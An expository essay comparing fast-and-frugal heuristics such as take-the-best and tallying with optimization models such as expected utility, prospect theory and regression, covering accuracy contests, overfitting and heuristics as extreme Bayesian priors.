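# Fast-and-frugal heuristics as rivals to optimization models in predicting decisions

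## Two ways to predict a decision maker

A fast-and-frugal heuristic is a short rule for making a decision by looking up a few pieces of information in a set order and ignoring the rest. With an optimization model, the modeller chooses a quantity, such as expected utility, and predicts that the person will take the option that has the most of it. Psychologists and economists have used both kinds of model to predict which gambles people accept, which products they buy and how they judge uncertain facts, and they disagree about which kind predicts better.

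Much of the dispute goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone with wide and clear knowledge of the circumstances, stable preferences, and enough skill in calculation to find the best available action. Simon wanted to replace this figure with a decision maker of ordinary knowledge and computing power. From the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in Berlin turned that idea into precise rules and tested them.

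From the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the word "heuristic" mostly for mental shortcuts that lead people into error. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) complain in *Homo Heuristicus* that one-word labels such as "availability" then replaced computational models. A fast-and-frugal heuristic, by contrast, must be specified precisely enough to run as a computer program.

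### One choice, four predictions

Suppose someone can have 4,000 with probability .80 (and otherwise nothing), or 3,000 for sure.

The oldest model multiplies each amount by its probability and adds up:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The gamble has an expected value of .80 × 4,000 = 3,200, which beats 3,000, so a person who maximizes expected value gambles.

In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli replaced the amounts of money with their utility, which grows more slowly than the money itself:

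EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

Expected utility theory makes no prediction here until someone specifies the utility function u. It predicts the sure 3,000 if u(3,000)/u(4,000) exceeds .80. With u(x) = xᵃ, that happens for any exponent below about .78. A square-root utility gives the gamble a value of 50.6 and the sure sum 54.8, so the theory predicts the sure sum, but with an exponent of .88 it predicts the gamble.

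Expected utility theory uses one choice to predict another. Someone who prefers a sure 3,000 to a .80 chance of 4,000 should also prefer a .25 chance of 3,000 to a .20 chance of 4,000, because dividing both probabilities by four leaves their ratio at .80. *One-reason decision-making* (Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer, 2008) calls this kind of prediction conditional, since the choice in the second pair depends on the choice in the first. Kahneman and Tversky gave people both pairs in the 1970s. *The Priority Heuristic* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig) reports that 80% took the sure 3,000 in the first pair but 65% preferred the 4,000 in the second, a combination of majority choices that no utility function can produce.

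Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) repairs expected utility by bending the probabilities as well as the money. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give gains and losses their own value functions:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

They also give probabilities a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, the parameter δ replaces γ. The theory is "cumulative" because the weight on a gain is w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting strictly more). The weight on a loss is calculated the same way, using the chances of losing at least that much and of losing strictly more. When a gamble offers one prize or nothing, the prize's weight is w(p).

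Tversky and Kahneman estimated the five parameters separately for 25 graduate students, from choices between gambles and sure amounts. The medians were α = .88, β = .88, λ = 2.25, γ = .61 and δ = .69. The λ of 2.25 means that losing 100 weighs 2.25 times as much as winning 100. With these parameters, 4,000 has a value of about 1,478 and 3,000 a value of about 1,148. The weight of a .80 chance is only about .607, so the gamble scores 898, well below the 1,148 for the sure 3,000. The gamble loses because of the probability weighting; with the unweighted .80 it would score 1,183 and win. In the second pair, the weights are about .261 and .291, the scores are 386 and 334, and CPT predicts the choice of the 4,000 gamble.

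A lexicographic rule predicts the same two choices without any multiplication. Under this rule, the person compares the worst outcomes first. In the first pair these are 0 and 3,000, which is a large gap, so the person takes the sure sum. In the second pair both are 0, so the person goes on to later criteria. The priority heuristic of Brandstätter and colleagues, a rule of this type with fixed thresholds for what counts as a large gap, predicts that the person will then choose the option with the bigger prize.

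| Model | 4,000 at .80, or 3,000 for sure | 4,000 at .20, or 3,000 at .25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected utility, square-root u | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| CPT, 1992 medians | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Lexicographic rule (priority heuristic) | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Majority of people | 3,000 (80%) | 4,000 (65%) |

CPT and the lexicographic rule make the same predictions for both pairs, so these choices cannot show which one predicts better, although the models have little in common. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer list three assumptions shared by expected value, expected utility and most of the theories derived from them: each option has a value that doesn't depend on the other option, that value takes in all the available information, and strength on one attribute can make up for weakness on another. The lexicographic rule makes none of these assumptions.

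### As-if models and step-by-step rules

Modellers often treat expected utility and its relatives as "as-if" models, which are meant to predict a choice but not to describe the process behind it. A model may raise 4,000 to the power .88, for example, though nobody supposes that a gambler does. The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of this approach. He argued that a model in which an expert billiard player solves equations of motion may predict the player's shots very well, even though the player does not solve them. Likewise, firms can behave as if they maximized returns without any manager drawing a cost curve. On this view, a theory should be judged only by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

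Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the lecture for that year's Nobel prize in economics, answered that Friedman's test was too easy to pass. Economists mostly checked their theories against aggregate data, about which rival theories often make the same predictions. For example, utility maximization implies that people buy less of a good when its price rises. But the economist Gary Becker had shown that many other decision rules, including irrational ones, imply this too, because a price change alters what people can afford. Single decisions distinguish better between theories, and Simon noted that researchers can observe them directly, even second by second.

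Friedman's standard judges a model only by its predictions, so it does not favour optimization. By that standard, a lexicographic rule that predicts new choices better than cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is the better model. A heuristic can also be proved wrong in more ways, because it specifies which information a person looks up and when they stop looking, and an experimenter can check both.

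Simon's own alternative was satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough. The person sets an aspiration level, considers options as they turn up, and takes the first that meets it. Someone looking for a flat might take the first one under 900 a month within half an hour of work, without checking whether the next is better.

*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) argues against treating this as optimization with search costs included. To stop at the optimal moment, the flat-hunter would have to estimate the likely benefits and costs of every further viewing, which can take more knowledge and calculation than the original problem. The paper quotes the economist Thomas Sargent, who understood bounded rationality as constrained optimization and objected that it adds parameters. This is a reasonable objection to constrained optimization,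 but it applies much less to a rule with fixed steps.

Todd and Gigerenzer build such rules from three parts. A search rule gives the order in which to look things up, a stopping rule ends the search, and a decision rule turns the findings into a choice. Their opening example is a decision tree for heart-attack patients, designed by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues. The doctor first checks systolic blood pressure. If it is below 91, the patient is high risk and the search ends. Otherwise the doctor checks age, and a patient younger than 62.5 is low risk. If the patient is older, the doctor checks for sinus tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat). Take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some criterion, has the same three parts.

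### Being right about the world and being right about a person

Breiman's tree sorted patients more accurately than some rather complex statistical methods that used far more measurements. This result does not show how doctors sort patients. A doctor who has never seen the tree may weigh every reading on the chart.

A heuristic can judge the world accurately and still predict a decision maker's choices poorly, so the two abilities need separate scores. People who write about heuristics often confuse them. Suppose a fast-and-frugal tree and a doctor each classify eight of ten patients correctly. The tree predicts all ten of the doctor's verdicts if both err on the same two patients, but only six if their errors don't overlap.

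Todd and Gigerenzer's research programme has one stage for testing how well a rule performs in real environments and another for finding out whether people use it. They report that portfolios of shares in companies people recognized by name matched and often beat those of professional stock pickers, but add that this does not prove that investors choose by recognition.

People learn from experience, so if a heuristic works well, they should drift towards using it. Friedman similarly argued that firms far from maximizing returns tend not to survive. But this kind of selection favours any rule that works, so a weighted sum that works as well as a heuristic would also survive. The argument makes it plausible that people use a good heuristic, but it cannot replace a test of whether they do.

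The accuracy claim hardly applies to gambles. Someone who prefers a sure 3,000 to a gamble has made no factual mistake, so the models can be compared only by how many choices they predict.

### Fitting and predicting

Researchers have disagreed as much about how to count those predictions as about the models. Adjusting a flexible model until it reproduces known choices is fitting, not prediction, and a good fit can come from matching accidents in the data, which is called overfitting. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate overfitting with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 observations. Each increase in degree brought the curve closer to the sample, but the error on observations outside the sample first fell and then rose, and a curve of degree four predicted best.

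The remedy is a holdout test, in which researchers fit the model's parameters to some of the choices and score the model on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts of the data held out and averages the scores.

A person might face six similar choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and pick sure, sure, gamble in the first three and sure, gamble, gamble in the last three. A simple fitted model forecasts whichever option the person has picked more often. Fitted to the first half, it forecasts "sure" and gets one of the last three right. Fitted to the second half, it forecasts "gamble" and gets one of the first three right. It therefore matches four of the six choices in fitting but only two in cross-validation. A fixed rule, "always forecast sure", has nothing to adjust and matches three of the six in both. One split of six choices proves very little, so researchers average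 over many splits and many people.

Which model predicts better can depend on the amount of data. Suppose 80% of a population choose the sure option 70% of the time, and the other 20% choose the gamble 70% of the time. The fixed rule "forecast sure" correctly predicts .80 × .70 + .20 × .30 = 62% of new choices, however much data there is, because it cannot learn that some people prefer the gamble. The fitted model correctly predicts 58% after one observed choice per person, 61% after three and 63% after five, and approaches 70% with enough observations. After three observations, it also reproduces an average of 79% of the choices it was fitted to, so a contest scored on fit would favour it while it still predicts new choices slightly less well than the fixed rule.

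Statisticians describe the trade-off by splitting the expected error of a prediction:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all possible samples. Variance is the error from the model's sensitivity to the particular sample. A rule with no free parameters has no variance. Its bias depends on how well its builder guessed, and more data will not reduce that bias. A flexible model usually has less bias and more variance, and its variance shrinks as the sample grows. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that the better method can depend on sample size, so the result of a comparison at one sample size may not hold at another.

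"No free parameters" also needs careful reading, because a model that fits this description may still have been shaped by data. Brandstätter and colleagues fixed the order of steps in the priority heuristic before their main tests, but they chose it using earlier findings and an experiment with 41 students, and they call one of its thresholds a "first, crude estimate". CPT likewise has no free parameters in any test that uses the 1992 medians unchanged, as the calculation above did. Those medians came from gambles of at most a few hundred dollars, so applying them to 4,000 is an extrapolation. But Kahneman and Tversky had known for years how people answer this problem when they chose the shape of their functions, so the extrapolation is hardly blind.

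### When the other side also chooses

In a game, a player's best action depends on what others do. The standard optimization model is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, suppose two shops each set a high or a low price. If both price high, each earns 5, and if both price low, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it earns 7 and the other earns 1. Both shops pricing low is an equilibrium, because a shop that raised its price alone would fall from 3 to 1. If both price high, either shop could go from 5 to 7 by cutting its price, so that is not an equilibrium.

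Equilibrium reasoning predicts low prices even if the shops know they will meet for ten rounds. Both will price low in the last round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to keep its price high in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The tit-for-tat heuristic starts with a high price and then copies the rival's previous price. Two shops that follow it earn 5 a round instead of 3. This example doesn't show whether real shopkeepers or laboratory subjects play that way.

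The same choice of models arises for trained artificial agents. Todd and Gigerenzer offered heuristics as models of "both living organisms and artificial systems". Engineers train a reinforcement-learning agent by giving it a numerical reward for some outcomes and adjusting it so that it collects more. People often predict the trained agent's behavior by assuming that it maximizes that reward, or some other quantity it came to pursue during training. But an agent that follows a short rule may have collected just as much reward. If the exit was in the top right corner of every training maze, an agent that heads for the exit and one that heads for the top right corner will have behaved identically. An observer can tell them apart only in a maze with the exit somewhere else.

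## Take-the-best against multiple regression in twenty data sets

The best-known evidence for fast-and-frugal heuristics comes from computer contests that test simple rules and statistical models on the same factual questions. The first contest asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, used the 3,403 possible pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. They recorded nine yes-or-no facts about each city as cues to its population.

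Some cues are better than others. The validity of a cue is the share of right answers it gives when it gives an answer at all:

v = R / (R + W)

A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue points to the larger city and W is the number in which it points to the smaller one. Pairs in which both cities have the feature, or neither does, don't count. When only one city has a soccer team in the top league, that city is larger 87% of the time, so this cue has a validity of .87. A cue no better than guessing would have a validity of .50.

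### Hamburg or Cologne?

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Exposition site | .91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | .87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | .78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | .77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | no | yes |
| University | .71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | .56 | no | no |
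| In former East Germany | .51 | no | no |

Someone who uses take-the-best first checks whether they recognize both cities' names. If they recognize only one, they choose that city. If they recognize both, they go down the cues in order of validity and stop at the first on which the cities differ. Hamburg and Cologne have the same values on the first four cues. The fifth is whether the city is a state capital. Hamburg is and Cologne is not, so the search ends there and the person chooses Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg had about 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne 950,000.

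With tallying, the person counts the yeses. Each city has five, so the person has to guess. If each yes adds its validity to the city's score instead of one point, Hamburg wins 4.04 to 4.02.

Take-the-best wrongly judges Leverkusen to be larger than Wuppertal. Neither city is a capital or an exposition site, and only Leverkusen has a soccer team, so the heuristic picks Leverkusen. Wuppertal has a university, an Intercity connection, a one-letter licence plate and a place in the industrial belt, while Leverkusen has little besides its team. Tallying therefore correctly picks Wuppertal, which is more than twice as large. Take-the-best is noncompensatory, so weaker cues cannot reverse its choice, however many favour Wuppertal.

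The most elaborate competitor was multiple regression. It finds the cue weights that minimize the squared error between the weighted sum of the cues and the actual populations, adjusting for overlap between cues.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the cities and averaged the results. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Two other linear rules were right only 62% of the time because they subtracted points for every "no", so a familiar city with many noes could lose to a city the simulated person had never heard of. The gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these rules choose a familiar city over an unfamiliar one, so it had little to do with how the rules weighed evidence.

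This first contest mostly measured fit, because no cities had yet been held out to test prediction. The regression weights were calculated from the true populations of all the cities, and take-the-best was given the true order of cue validities.

### Twenty environments, half of each held back

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) reran the contest with held-out data in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, a chapter of *Simple heuristics that make us smart*. Trained on half the cities, take-the-best answered 72% of questions about the other half correctly, against 71% for both regression and tallying. They then added nineteen other data sets, on subjects such as house prices, car accidents, mammals' sleep and rainfall after cloud seeding. These had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 18 cues. Most came from statistics textbooks, whose authors had usually chosen them as good examples of regression,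 so the selection hardly favoured the heuristics.

For each data set, Czerlinski and colleagues turned every numerical cue into a yes-or-no cue by splitting it at the median, and divided the objects at random into two halves. They used the first half to calculate the regression weights, the order of cues for take-the-best, and the direction of each cue, which is all that tallying needs. They then tested the strategies on pairs of objects from the second half and averaged the scores over 1,000 random splits. They also tested a version of take-the-best that goes through the cues in random order.

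The table gives the percentage of right answers, first in fitting and then in prediction. The number of cues is the average per decision over all twenty data sets.

| Rule | Cues used | All twenty | School dropout rates | Professors' salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 → 71 | 65 → 60 | 80 → 80 |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73 → 69 | 64 → 62 | 75 → 75 |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 → 68 | 72 → 54 | 83 → 80 |
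| Random cue order | 2.2 | 69 → 65 | 61 → 58 | 73 → 72 |

Regression fit the data best but predicted less accurately than both take-the-best and tallying. Czerlinski and colleagues had asked several prominent decision researchers to forecast the result, and these researchers expected regression to outperform take-the-best by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The averages combine very different results from individual data sets. Regression did worst on dropout rates at Chicago high schools, where its predictions were barely better than chance. Tallying predicted those rates best, ahead of take-the-best. Take-the-best and regression tied on professors' salaries at a college where rank had a validity of .98.

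Splitting cues at the median also discards information that regression could have used. When Czerlinski and colleagues reran the comparison with the exact numbers, regression rose from 68% to 76% and take-the-best from 71% to 76%. A tie is still remarkable for a rule that now usually stopped at the first or second cue, but it is a weaker result than the 71% to 68% lead that advocates of heuristics usually quote.

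The figure of 2.4 cues counts only those looked up while making a decision. Putting the cues in order beforehand requires looking at all of them across the training objects. This matters less if a rough order will do, so Czerlinski and colleagues tried learning the order from just ten objects. Take-the-best then scored 66%, five percentage points less than when it learned from half the data.

### Fewer numbers to get wrong

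Gigerenzer and Brighton explain results of this kind by the trade-off between bias and variance. If ordinary regression estimates p numbers from n objects, and the noise is independent with the same variance σ² for all objects, the variance of the predictions averages σ²p/n over the cue profiles in the training sample and is usually larger for new objects. For the dropout rates, regression estimates 18 weights and a constant from half of the 57 schools, so p/n is about 19/28, or .68. For the professors' salaries it is 6/25, or .24. The largest data set recorded the eggs of 395 fish with only three cues, which gives 4/197, or .02. Between fitting and prediction, regression's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for the schools, 3 for the professors and 0.4 for the fish. These drops follow the same order as p/n, but the fractions don't convert into percentage points because the formula concerns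 squared error and the contest counted right answers.

Take-the-best needs only the direction and order of the cues from the sample, so it has less to estimate than regression. A small error in a cue's validity does no harm unless it changes the order. The accuracy of take-the-best fell by about four percentage points on average, compared with nine for regression. But take-the-best also has a bias that more data would not remove, because it would still choose Leverkusen over Wuppertal even if it were trained on every city in the world.

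Tallying requires even less estimation than take-the-best, but it predicted slightly less accurately. One reason is that the direction of a weak cue is easy to get wrong in a small sample, and tallying gives that cue the same weight as the best one. When Czerlinski and colleagues dropped all cues with an estimated validity of .70 or less, tallying's accuracy rose from 69% to 71%, matching take-the-best.

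Another experiment kept the lexicographic rule and changed only how the cue order was learned. Ranking cues by validity ignores the overlap between them, so it seldom gives the best order for a sample. The handbook chapter *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes a test on the German cities in which a computer searched all 362,880 orders of the nine cues for the one that gave the most correct answers on half the cities. This order fitted the training half better than the validity order did, but predicted the other half worse. Since both orders were used in the same kind of rule, the difference must come from accidental patterns in the training half that the search picked up.

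Overfitting doesn't fully explain take-the-best's lead over regression. The lead tended to be larger when there were fewer objects per cue, but take-the-best also predicted body fat better in a sample of 218 men with 14 cues, where regression had plenty of data.

### When the remaining cues cannot change the answer

In some environments, ignoring most cues introduces no bias to offset the benefit of low variance. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that a linear rule with noncompensatory weights always gives the same answers as take-the-best with the cues in the same order. Weights are noncompensatory when each is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, as in 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

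To prove this, suppose two objects agree on every cue before cue k, and cue k favours A. The earlier cues add the same amount to both totals. Cue k puts A ahead by its weight wₖ, and B can recover at most the sum of the later weights, which is smaller than wₖ. So A has the higher total, and take-the-best also chooses A. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, an object with only the first feature beats one with the other two by 4 to 3. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, it would lose by 4 to 5, and the two rules would disagree.

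If the best linear rule for an environment has noncompensatory weights, no linear rule can beat take-the-best with the same cue order. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues report that 4 of the 20 environments had such weights. The theorem guarantees that take-the-best matches the best linear rule in those four, but it doesn't cover the other 16. It also can't explain why take-the-best would beat a linear rule, since that advantage must come from errors in estimating the weights.

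Dominance covers many more pairs. One object dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Munich and Cologne have the same cue values except that Munich is a state capital, so Munich dominates, and every rule that counts each cue in the right direction chooses it, whatever the weights. Neither Hamburg nor Cologne dominates the other, because only Hamburg is a state capital and only Cologne has a one-letter licence plate. But in a running count of yeses down the table, Hamburg is never behind and is ahead after the state-capital cue. This weaker relation is called cumulative dominance, and any weights that decrease from each cue to the next will favour Hamburg. The computer scientist Özgür Şimşek found that dominance, cumulative dominance and noncompensatory weights are all common in a large collection of natural data sets.

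This helps to explain why such different rules had such similar scores. Hogarth and Karelaia calculated how often various rules find the best of several options in twenty simulated and four real data sets, and likewise found that sensible heuristics generally make similar choices in many environments. But rules that agree can all be wrong. Munich also dominates Hamburg, because it has a one-letter licence plate and the two cities have the same values on the other cues. Take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum with positive weights therefore all choose Munich, although Hamburg is larger.

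The number of cues also matters, especially for the comparison with tallying. At least log₂N yes-or-no cues are needed to give each of N objects a unique profile. Martignon and Hoffrage call information scarce when there are no more cues than that. They checked all the possibilities for environments of fewer than 1,000 objects and found that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most of the scarce ones. Tallying improves with many cues because the weaker cues can correct the stronger ones' mistakes. The two data sets in the table fit this pattern. For 51 professors, the threshold is 5.7 cues, and take-the-best led tallying by five points with five cues. For 57 schools, the threshold is 5.8, and tallying led by two points with eighteen cues.

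### Stronger opponents

Plain regression was a weak benchmark in the smaller data sets. With 18 cues and only 28 schools, a statistician would normally regularize the model, adding a penalty that shrinks the weights and so reduces their variance. Take-the-best's three-point lead over unregularized regression is weak evidence of how it would do against a well-built model.

In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) used the German cities again to test a neural network and exemplar models, which judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones. Take-the-best did well, but so did the others, and Chater and colleagues did not see this as a strong reason to prefer it as a model of the mind. *Simple heuristics that make us smart* reports figures from an earlier version of these simulations. With small training samples, take-the-best beat every competitor, by as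 much as ten points. Once the training set passed about 40%, the competitors moved ahead, by at most about five points.

Henry Brighton later compared take-the-best with two machine-learning algorithms that build decision trees from data. When the algorithms had only a small sample of cities to learn from, take-the-best nearly always predicted the remaining cities better. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) argue more generally that heuristics are more than second-best solutions that save effort, and that they help explain how organisms make accurate inferences from limited information.

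This is a good reply where information is limited, as it usually is in the cities task. Hardly anyone, German or not, knows all nine facts about even a third of these cities. But the reply implies that the ranking depends on sample size, and take-the-best did worse in a further comparison on the same twenty data sets. Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tested a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how the cues depend on one another as well as how they relate to the criterion. According to Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, the network took days to compute and predicted better than take-the-best by up to three percentage points on average. A simpler Bayesian model that treats the cues as independent scored between the two.

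The contests support the claim that a rule using about a third of the cues often comes close to the best available method and can beat more complex ones when there is little data to learn from. Ignoring most of the cues does not give the most accurate predictions in general, but the results still surprised researchers who had assumed that using less information must make predictions much less accurate.

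These scores measure how well a model infers facts, such as dropout rates or salaries in the twenty-environment study, rather than how well it predicts a person's choices. The 1996 simulations used data from people only to find out how recognition relates to city size, by having 26 students in Chicago indicate which German cities they recognized. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed "for the moment" that take-the-best describes how people reason, and asked only how accurate such people would be.

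Giving people the same quiz and counting how many of their answers take-the-best predicts would not help much either. Someone who says that Munich is larger than Cologne might have stopped at the first cue that differed, counted yeses or weighed all nine cues. Wuppertal and Leverkusen make a better test, because take-the-best and tallying predict different answers. If someone who knows the cue values says "Wuppertal", take-the-best has predicted their answer wrongly, even though Wuppertal is the larger city.

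## Simple rules as extreme cases of regularized regression

Ordinary regression did badly in the smaller of the twenty data sets partly because nothing stopped its weights from following accidents in the sample. Ridge regression, a standard remedy since 1970, adds a penalty for large weights. It picks the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The matrix X holds the cue values in the training comparisons and y holds the outcomes, so the first term is the squared error. The second term is the penalty θ times the sum of the squared weights. When θ = 0, this is ordinary regression, and a larger θ pulls every weight closer to zero.

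Bayesian statisticians interpret the penalty as a prior, a belief about the weights before seeing any data. Ridge regression corresponds to the belief that each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance η². If the noise in the outcomes has variance σ², then θ = σ²/η², so a narrower bell curve is a stronger prior and gives a larger penalty.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that tallying and take-the-best make the same choices as a Bayesian regression with an infinitely strong prior.

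### Pulling the weights toward a rule

Zero is an odd starting guess for a cue that everyone expects to help. Nobody thinks that the builders' experience has no bearing on the quality of a new house, as Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, point out. They pull the weights toward those of a heuristic, w_prior, instead:

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w − w_prior‖²

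At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2X′(y − Xw) + 2θ(w − w_prior) = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (X′X + θI)⁻¹(X′y + θw_prior)

where X′ is the transpose of X and I is the identity matrix. At θ = 0 the prior drops out and ordinary regression remains. As θ grows, the terms containing it swamp X′X and X′y, and w approaches w_prior.

Suppose someone has learned which city is larger in each of seven pairs, and knows two cues. In three pairs, both cues point to the larger city. In another three, the cities differ only on the first cue, which is right. In the last pair they differ only on the second cue, which is wrong. The first cue has a validity of 6/6 and the second 3/4. If a cue scores 1 when it is right, −1 when it is wrong and 0 when the cities do not differ, every outcome is 1 and

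X′X = [6 3; 3 4], X′y = (6, 2)

The 6 and 4 on the diagonal count the pairs in which each cue differs, and the 3s count the pairs in which both cues point to the same city. Each entry of X′y is one cue's number of right answers minus its number of wrong ones.

Tallying gives both cues the same weight. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues fit that shared weight to the training data, which here gives w_prior = (.5, .5). With θ = 5, the weights must satisfy

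11w₁ + 3w₂ = 8.5

3w₁ + 9w₂ = 4.5

so w₁ = .70 and w₂ = .27. The table gives the weights at three penalties and in the limit, with the choices they lead to in new pairs.

| θ | First weight | Second weight | Only the second cue differs | The cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (regression) | 1.20 | −.40 | choose against it | follow the first |
| 5 | .70 | .27 | follow it | follow the first |
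| 100 | .51 | .49 | follow it | follow the first |
| Infinite (tallying) | .50 | .50 | follow it | guess |

Ordinary regression gets all seven training pairs right, but only by giving the second cue a negative weight. It attributes the three pairs that both cues got right to the first cue, and bases the second cue's weight on the one pair that only the second cue could decide. Any θ above about 1.4 makes that weight positive. At every finite θ the first cue keeps the larger weight, so the model still reflects that the first cue is better, which tallying ignores.

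For take-the-best, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues scale the cues by powers of two, so that the prior weights are in the ratio 1, 2, 4 and so on, from the least to the most valid cue. These weights are noncompensatory, so they give the same answers as take-the-best.

### Tallying and take-the-best as limits

The 2018 paper derives tallying in another way. For their half-ridge model, Parpart and colleagues keep the bell curve centred on zero but assume that the direction of every cue is known, so they remove the half of the curve with the wrong sign. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights still shrink toward zero, but they also become equal, because each approaches the average of the remaining half, η√(2/π), or about .80η. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which of two options scores higher, so equal weights of any size amount to tallying.

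The training data lose their effect because their influence shrinks faster than the weights do. In ordinary ridge regression with a strong prior and a noise variance of 1, each weight is roughly η² times the corresponding entry of X′y. With η = .01, the two cues above would get weights of about .0006 and .0002. Half a bell curve with the same η has an average of .008, so the difference of .0004 between the cues hardly matters, and it matters even less as η falls. Without cutting the bell curve in half, the ratio of the weights stays near three to one, and ridge regression never becomes tallying.

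Parpart and colleagues obtained take-the-best from a prior that suppresses covariation, the overlap between cues that regression adjusts for. They found that the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, also ends in tallying when the cue directions are known, though one might expect it to produce take-the-best.

They make as many copies of the outcome as there are cues and pair each copy with one cue. Every cue may help to predict every copy, but the penalty falls only on weights that link a cue to another cue's copy. With no penalty, all the copies yield the ordinary regression prediction. With an infinite penalty, each copy depends on its own cue alone, and the weight is

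(R − W)/(R + W) = 2v − 1

where R and W are the cue's right and wrong answers and v is its validity. In the seven pairs, the first cue gets a weight of 1 and the second .5. If the two cues disagree about a new pair, the copies predict 1 and −.5. Parpart and colleagues then follow the prediction furthest from zero, which comes from the most valid cue that differs, just as in take-the-best.

The prior only partly explains this result. If Parpart and colleagues count the signs of the predictions instead, the same prior at the same strength produces tallying. Take-the-best's reliance on a single cue therefore comes from the final decision rule, which they added by hand. They also acknowledge that the model is misspecified because it treats one outcome as several.

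### The twenty data sets again

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the twenty data sets from the 1999 contest. They trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, with about twenty strengths of prior between the two extremes, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining comparisons over 1,000 random splits. The half-ridge model predicted best at an intermediate strength in every data set and at every training size.

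In these half-ridge tests, regression with no penalty also beat tallying, which reverses the earlier result. Parpart and colleagues had supplied the correct direction of every cue, so regression could no longer give a cue the wrong sign. This suggests that wrong signs caused much of regression's poor performance in small samples.

When the models had to learn the cue directions from 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying again beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 data sets and take-the-best in 18, as Parpart and colleagues report in the appendix to their 2018 paper. Intermediate priors did better still. The main text states that performance peaked at an intermediate prior in all 20 data sets, but the appendix states only that it "usually" did for the version whose extreme case is take-the-best.

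Sampling comparisons rather than objects makes the test a little easier, because the same city can appear in both training and test pairs. Parpart and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with separate objects for training and testing, as in the 1999 contest. Accuracy fell by a few percentage points, with the largest losses near the regression end, but it still peaked in roughly the same place.

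A more serious limitation is that Parpart and colleagues found the best penalty from accuracy on the test comparisons. A learner has to choose it beforehand, and a small sample can be a poor guide. In the seven-pair example, leaving out each pair in turn and predicting it from the other six would favour θ = 0. Regression gets six pairs right and is reduced to guessing on the remaining pair, in which only the second cue differs. With any positive penalty toward tallying, the model gets the same six right and the remaining one wrong. But θ = 0 is the worst setting if the second cue is usually right when it is the only cue that differs.

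The best penalty strength hardly changed with the number of training comparisons, so a learner who had found a good penalty for one set of house prices could reuse it with a smaller set. But the learner would first need that experience with the environment, and take-the-best has no penalty to set.

### Priors that do little harm

A badly chosen penalty reduces accuracy less when the prior is centred on a heuristic. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues trained penalized logistic regression models, which predict the probability of an outcome, on 50 comparisons from each of the twenty data sets. Models centred on tallying or take-the-best stayed reasonably accurate at every penalty, because even an infinite penalty left them with a sensible heuristic. Ridge regression did well at moderate penalties but fell to chance at extreme ones.

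That collapse may be partly due to how the weights were computed. At any finite penalty, exact ridge weights would be tiny but still proportional to how often each cue had been right, and their signs would still determine the choice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention the limited precision of computers and grant that extreme penalties may not be a routine problem in practice.

A control condition supports their choice of prior. They shuffled the weights from an ordinary regression among the cues and used the result as w_prior. This prior was not robust, so the starting point has to suit the problem, not just differ from zero.

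Models with the heuristic priors also classified breast tumours robustly from nine cell features after training on 100 cases. The team then used simulated brain scans, where the true weights were known, to estimate the response to each of many closely spaced events. An established shortcut fits a separate model for each event and gives all the other events one shared weight. Shrinking a full regression moderately toward the shortcut's estimates produced smaller errors than either method alone.

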